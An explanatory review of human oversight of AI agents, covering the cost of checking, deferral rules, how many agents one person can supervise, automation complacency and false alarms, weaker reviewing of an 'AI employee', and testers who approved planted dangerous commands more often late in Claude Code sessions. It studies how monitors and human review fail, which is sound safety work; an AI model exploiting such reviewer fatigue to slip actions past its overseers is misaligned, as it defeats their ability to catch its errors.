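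Some kinds of work take much more effort to check than others. *The Checking Problem* (2026) contrasts copying fields from a document, where a reviewer can quickly compare the result with the original, with work that depends on judgement, where checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding. Full review can be worthwhile only for the first kind. A firm could make checking easier by requiring citations that reviewers can trace.

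*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that this problem will grow, because the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of verifying it. Checks remain expensive when they require scarce experts or when the results of a decision take months to appear. Firms under pressure to automate may then deploy unverified work rather than slow down. The argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how many firms will do this. The break-even rule can also lead to too little checking, because it counts only the costs that the firm enters. A wrongly rejected job applicant bears much of the loss, so a firm that counts only its own losses will check too little.

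The weakest assumption in the rule is that the reviewer's catch rate stays the same. A clerk may catch 60% of errors when she checks 20 payments a day but 15% when she checks 400. Only the first rate is above the 20% threshold, although neither the agent nor the clerk's knowledge has changed.

### Checking only the doubtful cases

If every action has the same chance of error, the rule is to check all of them or none. Checking only the doubtful actions is better when the agent can identify them. Suppose an error costs $500, a check costs $2 and the reviewer catches half the errors. Checking an action then saves money on average if its error probability is above 0.8%, ignoring the cost of wrongly blocking correct actions.

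Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, turn this idea into a test for deployment. The method, developed mainly at the data company Scale AI, first runs an agent on a set of cases and records its stated confidence and whether it succeeded. The evaluator then chooses a threshold. The system accepts results at or above it and sends the rest to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

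(share accepted × success rate among accepted cases) + (share reviewed × success rate of review)

For example, if the system accepts 70% of cases and 85% of those are correct, while reviewers resolve 90% of the rest correctly, the combined reliability is 86.5%. If the reviewed cases are so hard that reviewers get only 60% right, it falls to 77.5%. Referred cases are likely to be harder than average, so an employer can't simply use the reviewers' usual success rate.

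The evaluator picks the cheapest threshold that meets the reliability target, then tests it on new cases without adjusting it. The system passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval, not just the average, reaches the target.

Chatrath and colleagues tested the method on 16 agent systems using 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly on its own and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, however, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Agents with similar accuracy can therefore need different amounts of human review, depending on how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

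These results depend on an assumed success rate for human review, so Chatrath and colleagues also propose calculating the lowest success rate at which the system would still qualify. A hospital could compare that rate with its own reviewers' records. The 76% target is also modest, since nearly one audit in four would still be wrong.

An agent's confidence needs checking too, and this becomes harder as errors become rarer. *The Verification Tax* (2026) examines calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual success rate. On a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions and an error rate of about 16%, differences in calibration below about 2.8 percentage points were too small to verify, compared with about 0.6 points for accuracy. An employer with a few hundred checked invoices would know far less about whether an agent that reports 98% confidence is right 98% of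 the time. Asking another AI model to judge the answers doesn't remove the problem, because without known correct answers the worst-case error remains large.

### How many agents one person can supervise

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) proposed a way to estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate. Fan-out depends on how long a robot works acceptably without attention and how much attention it then needs before the person can leave it again.

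An agent that runs unattended for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention takes up two minutes in every twelve, or one-sixth of a person's time. The person could therefore supervise six such agents:

fan-out = (unattended time + attention time) ÷ attention time

These times are illustrative, and real ones are hard to observe. A manager can record when someone types an instruction, but most of the effort goes into understanding the situation and planning what to do. Olsen and Goodrich suggest calculating the attention time instead. The evaluator gives a person more robots than she can handle, counts how many remain productive on average, and divides the time a robot can run unattended by that number minus one. If a clerk keeps four agents productive and each can run unattended for ten minutes, each takes about 3.3 minutes of attention. *Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, also calculates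 the effort of interaction from measurements of fan-out.

The simple formula assumes that a person is available whenever an agent needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting:

fan-out = unattended time ÷ (attention time + waiting time) + 1

An average wait of three minutes reduces the fan-out in the example from six to three, because 10 ÷ (2 + 3) + 1 = 3.

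An agent may wait because its supervisor is busy with another agent or hasn't noticed that it needs attention. To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people to supervise four simulated drones on a military mission. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation, from a text table of the schedule to software that armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Each person completed one session with seven events that required replanning and another with 13.

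Unnoticed problems caused 63% of waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by 36% to 67%, with the smallest drop for the most automated system. People who received the computer's recommendations for avoiding busy periods had particular trouble in the harder session because they spent so much time perfecting the schedule that other drones waited. With only three people at each level, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the experiment shows how advice meant to reduce workload can take up attention that other tasks need.

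Both formulas treat their times as fixed, although the times change with the number of agents. A person with six agents takes longer than a person with two to choose which one to help and to recall what it was doing. Olsen and Goodrich thought that picking up the context was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become. Queues also grow as agents are added, so a three-minute wait measured with three agents would underestimate the wait with six. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit on how many vehicles someone could control rather than a prediction.

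Office agents may also break the assumption that agents are alike and work independently. A developer may have one agent changing a website and another changing the database behind it. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight reported running three sessions at a time, the most common arrangement. The developers sometimes failed to notice that an agent had stalled or needed an answer, causing the same kind of delay that dominated the drone experiment. One who ran five or six agents described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". All 14 worked in the researchers' organisation, and half were research interns, so other developers may manage differently.

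Long and colleagues then built a planning tool and a dashboard that shows which agents need attention. In short coding tasks, 16 developers supervised an average of 3.25 agents at their busiest with the tool, compared with 2.31 without it, and completed 63% more tickets per minute. They reported that keeping track of the agents took less effort, but they did not report significantly more control, or more success in redirecting agents that had gone wrong.

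An employer could raise the fan-out by letting people check less. If the clerk cuts her attention from two minutes to one, the basic formula gives 11 agents instead of six, even if she approves everything without reading it. Fan-out is therefore a poor measure of oversight unless the employer also measures how many errors the person catches. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), repeated approval requests can make review reflexive long before any failure is visible.

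Employers also need a realistic figure for the unattended time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. Ten steps could take seconds or hours, so an employer would have to time its own agents before using the formula.

### Who should make the decision

A confidence threshold considers only how likely the agent is to be wrong. Learning-to-defer algorithms also consider whether the person would do better. Such an algorithm learns from past cases that include both the correct answers and people's decisions. It then passes a case to a person when

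expected cost of the agent's error > expected cost of the person's error + cost of asking

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of judging an ordinary job application correctly and the recruiter has a 70% chance. A rule that refers every case below 85% confidence would send the application to the recruiter and probably make the result worse. The deferral rule leaves it with the agent, who is more likely to be right. For an applicant with an unusual career, the agent's chance might be 60% and the recruiter's 75%. If a mistake costs $500 and the recruiter's time costs $20, referral is worthwhile because it reduces the expected cost of mistakes by $75.

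The algorithm needs estimates of how well people handle each kind of case, and their performance may change once the algorithm is in use. A recruiter who receives only unusual applications gets less practice with ordinary ones. If the algorithm was trained on decisions she made with ten minutes per application, it will overestimate how well she does with two.

People may also try less hard when an AI makes most of the decisions. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models this reaction. A firm chooses whether an AI or a person, such as a hiring manager, has the final say over a set of options. The values of the options are unknown at first. The AI identifies them with probability E, and the manager does so with probability e, which rises with her effort.

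The firm and the manager may prefer different options. The firm gains B from its preferred option and αB from the manager's, where α is at most 1. The manager gains b from her preferred option and βb from the firm's, where β is also at most 1. If neither the manager nor the AI learns anything, they choose a neutral option worth nothing.

If the manager has authority, she chooses her own favourite when she has found it and otherwise follows the AI's recommendation. The firm's expected value is eαB + (1 − e)EB. If the AI has authority, it chooses the firm's favourite when it has found it and otherwise accepts the manager's suggestion. The firm's expected value is then EB + (1 − E)eαB.

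The manager increases her effort until the burden of a little more equals its expected benefit. Under AI authority, her effort matters only when the AI finds nothing, so the return on it is (1 − E)b. Under her own authority, the return is (1 − Eβ)b, because finding her favourite also lets her avoid the AI's choice. This is at least as large as the return under AI authority, so she works at least as hard when she has the final say. Athey and colleagues warn that people may "fall asleep at the wheel" under AI authority. Effort can also fall when the manager keeps authority, because she can fall back on a good AI's choice.

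The table gives a worked example with B = 100, b = 1, α = 0.8, β = 0.5 and an effort cost of e² ÷ 2.

| Chance that the AI finds the answer | Manager's chance if she has authority | Manager's chance if the AI has authority | Value to firm, manager's authority | Value to firm, AI's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no useful AI) | 100% | 100% | 80 | 80 |
| 40% | 80% | 60% | 72 | 68.8 |
| 90% | 55% | 10% | 84.5 | 90.8 |

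The mediocre AI leaves the firm worse off than having no AI, no matter who makes the decisions, because the manager's lost effort outweighs the AI's contribution. The firm does best with the excellent AI in charge, but the manager then has little reason to make an effort and contributes almost nothing in the cases the AI can't resolve, so the employer can't count on her to resolve them.

Athey and colleagues derive four kinds of AI that a firm might want. A replacement AI is good enough to take over the decision. An augmentation AI helps a person who keeps authority and works about as hard as before. A firm might also choose an "unreliable" AI, which finds the answer less often than it could, so that people stay alert. Or it might choose an "antagonistic" AI, whose recommendations the manager dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid them. The firm's calculation leaves out the harm these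 designs would do to job applicants and others.

The basic version of the model also assumes that the AI either finds the answer or makes no recommendation, so the manager always knows when her own work is needed. The researchers relax this assumption to study biased recommendations. A language model can give a confident wrong answer, and a manager who works only when the AI makes no recommendation would miss it. The model also leaves out professional pride, fear of blame and legal duties, any of which could keep a manager working hard after the AI has taken over the decision.

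## Laboratory experiments on people who monitor, use or approve automation

To use the formulas for alarms, reviews and fan-out, an employer has to know how well people watch, check and respond. Psychologists have measured this in laboratories for decades, and many of their experiments bear on an argument about control rooms. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people an arbitrary collection of others, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at both, and they get worse when the machine runs smoothly for long periods.

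### The tasks that automation leaves over

Bainbridge, writing about aircraft and process plants such as chemical works, cited studies showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

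A person monitoring a machine also needs to know what it should be doing. Bainbridge called this monitoring an impossible task, because firms install computers to make decisions faster than people can and to weigh more factors. The operator therefore can't check the computer's decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make those decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule them.

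Taking over is even harder, partly because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, but after a long time spent watching, may overshoot and have to correct like a beginner. Such mistakes matter more because something has usually gone wrong with the process by the time the operator takes over. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

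Help from a computer can also add work. Bainbridge described a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer aid, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

She suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Where stopping is simple and cheap, she thought the system should shut itself down. Its failures should be obvious, and if a person has to monitor its decisions, it should make them by a method and at a pace that the person can follow, even if another method is more efficient. She warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Her warning also applies to employers who plant known errors in an agent's output, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest, although employers can limit the damage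 by telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted.

Bainbridge thought that the most successful systems might need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice. She also worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once controlled them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. An office could have the same problem if the people who check an agent's invoices learned the job before the office started using the agent.

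The paper bases its argument on other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own. It implies that people will miss more faults when a machine has behaved steadily, and that they will cope worse with a breakdown when the machine had been doing more of the work. Both predictions can be tested in a laboratory.

### Steady automation and missed failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested the first prediction. They had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. Each person steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the person was supposed to catch.

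For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose automation kept changing. The researchers took this as the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance.

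In a further test, participants had only to monitor the automation. They caught its failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether its reliability was constant. This qualifies Bainbridge's claim about the half-hour limit, at least for sessions as short as these. The participants could watch well enough when they had nothing else to do, but stopped watching when other tasks competed for their attention. Employers usually introduce an agent so that people can do other work, so a clerk who glances at an invoice agent between phone calls is in the situation that produced complacency.

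Experience doesn't seem to prevent complacency. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that it affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. The review also found that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. A second reviewer may therefore repeat the first one's mistake.

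### False alarms do more damage than misses

A monitoring agent can raise false alarms or miss real problems, and people respond differently to each kind of error. Researchers distinguish between compliance, which is acting when the agent raises an alarm, and reliance, which is leaving things alone when it doesn't. In theory, false alarms should weaken compliance because people learn to ignore the alarm, and misses should weaken reliance because people learn to keep checking for themselves. If the two effects were separate, a designer could decide which kind of error to allow based on whether compliance or reliance matters more.

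Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The student had to press a key if the gauge's value went outside a permitted range, which changed every 30 seconds. After 20 practice trials, there were 80 trials of 30 seconds each, and the gauge went out of range in half of them.

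The students worked in four groups. One had no help. In the other three, a synthesised voice announced failures, perfectly in one group, with many false alarms in another, and with many misses in the third. The researchers told these students in advance whether the voice was reliable and, if not, which kind of error it tended to make. The table shows how well each group told failures from normal operation, where a score of zero would mean guessing.

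| Aid | Failures announced, out of 40 | False alarms in 40 normal trials | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 2.61 |

Students whose aid raised false alarms did worse than those whose aid missed failures and those who had no aid. They did worse even though the false-alarm aid flagged every real failure and 56% of its alarms were true, compared with only 15% in the earlier invoice example.

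The false alarms also harmed the joystick task, as students with this aid steered less accurately while the voice was silent than those with the perfect aid. This suggests that they were still checking the gauge, although they had no reason to because the aid never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms weaken both compliance and reliance, while misses mainly weaken reliance. In some other experiments, misses also reduced compliance, and in others the effects of false alarms and misses were largely separate.

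Students with the miss-prone aid behaved more sensibly. They caught about 95% of the failures that the aid missed, because they knew they had to look. They also responded to every correct alarm, but they had to give the gauge extra attention.

For an employer setting an alarm threshold, the result means that a false alarm can do more harm than taking up the time someone spends investigating it. It may also make people uneasy when the alarm is silent and distract them from other work. However, the experiment doesn't justify setting every threshold high, because students who missed a failure lost only a bonus. The sizes of the differences are also uncertain, because each group had only eight students and one student was excluded for very poor steering.

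### Better routine work, worse recovery

Bainbridge's second prediction is that people will have difficulty resuming a task that a machine has been doing. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, because the person has stopped helping to control the process and has lost track of it. The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which Jamieson and Skraaning criticised as a guide to complex workplaces, combined 18 experiments to see whether the problem grows with the degree of automation.

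Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it did more within one of the four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens described, or if it extended to a later stage. They then ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely that ranking matched the ranking of the results. Tau is 1 if an outcome always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls and 0 if there is no pattern.

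| Outcome | Average tau | What happened with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation worked | 0.51 | Performance improved |
| Main task after the automation broke down | −0.34 | Performance worsened |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | People knew less about what was going on |
| Mental workload | −0.24 | Workload fell, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance |

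These results support Bainbridge. More automation improved routine work and somewhat reduced effort, but people coped worse when the automation failed. An employer who tests an agent only on normal days will therefore see most of the benefit but little of the trouble people have when it fails.

The drawbacks seemed most likely to appear when automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action. Alter's second role, providing information, includes both kinds of help. An agent in this role might summarise the strengths of a job application or recommend rejecting it. A hiring manager who gets a summary still has to think about what it means, but one who gets a recommendation can skip that step and then has less to go on if the recommendation is wrong.

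Tau measures the direction and consistency of a pattern but not its size, so an employer can't use the results to estimate how many more mistakes to expect after a breakdown. Results also varied between experiments. In one, the degree of automation made no measurable difference to any outcome, and in a few others, performance after a breakdown didn't change. Although the average is good evidence that a risk exists, it can't be used to reliably predict how large the risk will be in a particular workplace.

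### When a person and an AI do worse together

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues compared people working with AI against the better of the two working alone. This tests whether a person adds anything to an AI system, which comparing degrees of automation does not. On average, the combination did worse. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while results were better in tasks that involved creating content. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better.

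One likely reason is that the person makes the final decision without knowing when to overrule the agent. If an agent judges ordinary invoices more accurately than a clerk, their joint result gets worse each time she overrules a correct judgement. A clerk who is more accurate than the agent is also more likely to recognise which of its suggestions to ignore. This fits the logic of learning-to-defer algorithms.

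Doing better than both the person alone and the agent alone is a demanding standard, though. A clerk with an agent may do worse than the agent alone but still better than she would without it. Average accuracy also gives little weight to rare disasters. A reviewer who slightly lowers the success rate on ordinary cases could still be worth having if she stops one ruinous payment a year. Experiments on reviewing can test whether she would stop it.

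### Reviewing the work of an "AI employee"

Some firms now give AI agents names, job titles and a place on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes how managers check an agent's work. Wiles is at Boston University, and her co-authors are at the BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of the consultancy BCG. Their March 2026 draft is marked preliminary.

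The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. About 23% worked at organisations that listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. About a week later, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. Participants had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors. Human resources managers received job descriptions and finance managers received budget documents.

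The researchers randomly varied only what they told the managers about who wrote the drafts. One group heard that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool. Another heard that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on the department's organization chart. The third group heard that the author was a human employee called Alex.

Across all the managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. A difference appeared only among managers whose own organisations already had AI agents on their charts. In this subgroup, describing the author as an AI employee instead of an AI tool had several effects:

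- The managers' accuracy score fell by about 7 points from 44, or 16%. The score combines the share of errors that they found with the share of their corrections that were right.
- Requests for a second review rose by 22 percentage points from 50%, in a version of the task where an unnecessary request cost the manager money.
- Managers assigned themselves about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents, and assigned the AI system about 8 points more.

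The human label had no similar effect, so the managers weren't simply relaxing because a subordinate had done the work. In *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles told the trade publication HRD that the managers seemed to be passing the problem along because they no longer saw it as their job. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* recounts an interview in which a manager described colleagues asking why "Kevin", their AI agent, had made a mistake, although nobody can discipline an AI agent.

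This gives some support to Shneiderman's preference for tools over teammates, but less than summaries of the study suggest. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee, but does not mention that the effect was limited to a subgroup. If that subgroup also made up 23% of those who finished the experiment, it had about 190 managers, or around 60 for each label. The researchers also did not randomly assign which firms put agents on their charts. They found that firm size, industry and the managers' own use of AI did not explain the pattern, but some other difference between the firms could.

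Wiles and colleagues paid managers for requesting a second review when they had found fewer than half of the errors, and penalised them for requesting one when they had found most. By this standard, managers in the subgroup made better decisions about when to ask for help if they had the "AI employee" label, so their extra requests were not just a way to pass responsibility to someone else. They checked less well, but were more likely to ask for help when they needed it. If the second reviewer is careful, a firm would recover some of the lost accuracy, but the review would take another person's time.

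Managers who thought they were checking an AI tool's output, at firms without agents on their organisation charts, found only about 42% of the errors, a less publicised figure that may matter more to employers. These managers were experienced, reviewed similar documents at work and knew that the drafts needed checking. The label lowered some managers' detection rates by a few points, but with five documents to check in 20 minutes, managers missed most of the errors whatever the author was called.

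### Approving an agent's commands

An approval prompt may show only a single command, which gives a person less to read than a manager has when reviewing a document. A session can bring dozens of these prompts, and the person has to notice a rare fault in a long series of harmless requests. This is close to the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought people couldn't sustain.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had this tested for Claude Code, its programming agent, and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An outside research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed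 text changed, so approving it did no harm.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Both figures are below the 20% at which checking payments broke even in the earlier invoice example. If a reviewer's catch rate can fall by two-thirds within a session, an employer who measures it on the first few prompts will greatly overestimate the review's value.

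However, repetition may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when the dangerous command appeared. Someone who approves everything quickly will reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than someone who reads each one, so the late group may have contained more careless testers from the start. In a stronger test, researchers would decide at random before each session whether the planted command came early or late, then compare everyone assigned to each position.

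Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study in an announcement that an automated check would replace most approval prompts by default, a decision that looks better if people perform poorly. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had stopped only six of the 116 it let through, so in this setting adding human review to the check would have helped little. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, which leaves unclear whether those who refused the dangerous ones were good at spotting danger or just refused more often.

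The setting could have made people seem less careful than they are. The testers were not working on their own code, and a sensible person might approve a destructive command in a test environment because there is nothing to destroy. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful. An independent team could learn a lot by repeating the experiment with developers working on copies of their own projects. The sabotage experiment that Long and colleagues cite supports the same conclusion, but noticing sabotage is a different task from refusing a command.

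### Stakes, training and months of habit

The low stakes in these studies could bias the results in either direction. Dixon's students earned $9 an hour plus bonuses, and Anthropic's testers could not damage anything. A clerk who might lose her job over a wrong payment has more reason to read carefully. But she also has deadlines, and if her colleagues approve nearly everything, refusing a payment may seem riskier to her than approving it. An experiment with a small bonus cannot establish which of these pressures is stronger.

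Training is also hard to reproduce in a laboratory. In most experiments on oversight, participants first encounter the system that day. The review of complacency found that experts are vulnerable to it too, so laboratory results can't be dismissed just because the participants are often students. However, practice at a task differs from knowledge of how a particular machine fails. Dixon's students caught nearly all of the aid's misses after the researchers told them to expect misses. A hospital or a bank could give its staff similar information about an agent if someone had measured its errors.

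The largest gap is in how long people use the automation. Participants in the 1993 experiment spent two hours with it, and Dixon's students spent about 40 minutes on the trials that counted. Bainbridge was concerned with skills that fade over years and with operators who never had them. Experiments this short can't show whether long use makes people better at oversight, because they learn which invoices an agent tends to get wrong, or worse, because they stop opening the invoices.

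Rare failures are also hard to study, because an experimenter can't wait for an agent that makes one serious error a month. Dixon and colleagues put 32 errors into each unreliable aid's 80 trials, which produced plenty of data but also kept reminding the students to be suspicious. Anthropic's study used one planted command per person, which is closer to normal work, but each participant supplied only a single yes or no, so the study needed more than a thousand people.

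Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more experiments of this kind would be enough. They think complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that nobody can deduce how they behave from performance on isolated tasks. They would rather observe people in realistic settings and derive design principles from those observations. An employer could do the equivalent by recording how many errors reviewers catch in their first week with an agent and again after six months.

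## Field trials of AI help and human–AI teams at work

In most field trials, people do their real jobs with an AI system, sometimes for months, and customers or patients depend on the result. Some researchers randomly assign people or tasks to work with or without AI, so any large difference in results probably comes from the AI. Others study firms that give staff the software at different times, and compare staff who have it with those still waiting. The main trials cover four of Alter's roles: providing information, providing capabilities, controlling and coproducing. Most measured how much people produced or how good a judge thought it was. The largest, on breast cancer screening, also followed patients long enough to count cancers that screening had not found.

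### Mammograms read by one radiologist or two

In standard double reading, two radiologists examine each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could make most second readings unnecessary without more cancers being missed. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or double reading. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the double-reading group.

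The software, Transpara, had two roles. It provided information by marking suspicious findings for the radiologists. Its second role was control, because it allocated their work using a risk score from 1 to 10 for each examination. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

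The results appeared in stages. The figures below for cancers found and workload come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The rest come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
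| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. Gommers and colleagues set a limit in advance that the rate with AI could be at most 20% higher than the standard rate. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. About 82 women in the AI group had interval cancers, compared with 93 in the standard group. AI-supported reading therefore met the limit, but the trial doesn't establish that it prevents interval cancers. The oncology site ecancer nevertheless reported a 12% reduction as a finding.

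The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret, because sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found. It increases when screening finds more cancers, even if interval cancers stay the same. With 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the women. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that hadn't reached the lymph nodes, although small tumours can also be slow-growing.

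Since everyone in the AI group got both the marks and the triage, nobody can tell how much each contributed. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another study, ScreenTrustCAD, which separated the two by adding AI as a third reader and hiding its results from the two radiologists. An examination with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. This protects the radiologists' independent judgement but gives up most of the savings because it keeps both human readings.

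Triage also depends on how well the score separates high-risk examinations from low-risk ones. In a retrospective test, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers but only 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, only one reader would have checked about one in eight of the screen-detected cancers, and the lower score might have reassured that reader. A newer version, which the trial did not test, gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers but did no better on interval cancers.

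If standard reading takes two readings per woman, a 44% cut in readings saves about 880 per 1,000 women. Clinics, however, have slightly more women to examine. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 participants, radiologists recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without, a difference of two per 1,000. In both groups, roughly a quarter of recalled women had cancer. Radiologists may also find reading an examination more mentally demanding when no colleague will read it afterwards.

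### Suggested replies for customer-support staff

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large business software company. Most worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small-business owners in the United States. The AI, built on GPT-3, suggested replies and linked to relevant documents. Its developer had adapted it using past conversations, giving extra weight to those of top performers. Staff could send, edit or ignore each suggestion. The AI's role was mainly to provide capabilities, since it drafted replies for people to use, but its links also provided information.

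The company introduced the software mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. It had only two trainers, so members of the same team got access at different times. The researchers compared the change in each person's results after they got access with the change in other people's results over the same months. Managers chose who got access first, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. A randomised pilot with about 50 workers gave similar results, but the records of its control group were missing, so the researchers compared the pilot's AI users with everyone else who lacked access.

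On average, staff resolved 15% more problems per hour, mostly because they finished chats sooner and handled more at once. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gain at 14% in their 2023 working paper, which is why older citations give the lower figure.

Less skilled and less experienced workers gained the most. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change in that measure and slight falls in resolution rate and customer satisfaction. New workers who had AI from the start resolved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that workers without AI took eight to ten months to reach. The researchers think the software passed on the habits of the best staff, who therefore had little to learn from it. It may also have distracted them or led them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

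Workers followed 38% of the software's suggestions on average. Those who followed the most in their first month gained nearly 25% in productivity, compared with 10% for those who followed the fewest. But the most skilled workers also followed more suggestions over time, even though these slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. Because the software learns from those conversations, later versions will have fewer original solutions to learn from if top performers increasingly send its drafts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of such a decline during the study.

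### Developers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result for experienced programmers. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 developers to work on software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The AI mainly provided capabilities, though Cursor's agent could also edit files and run commands.

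The measure was the percentage change in working time:

effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The raw difference was 34%, but the researchers adjusted it because the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be somewhat harder. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning experts 38%.

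Screen recordings showed that, with AI allowed, the developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work took 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The researchers also found evidence that the AI struggled with large, complex projects and lacked unwritten knowledge that the developers had built up over years. Because there were so few participants, they caution against relying on any single explanation.

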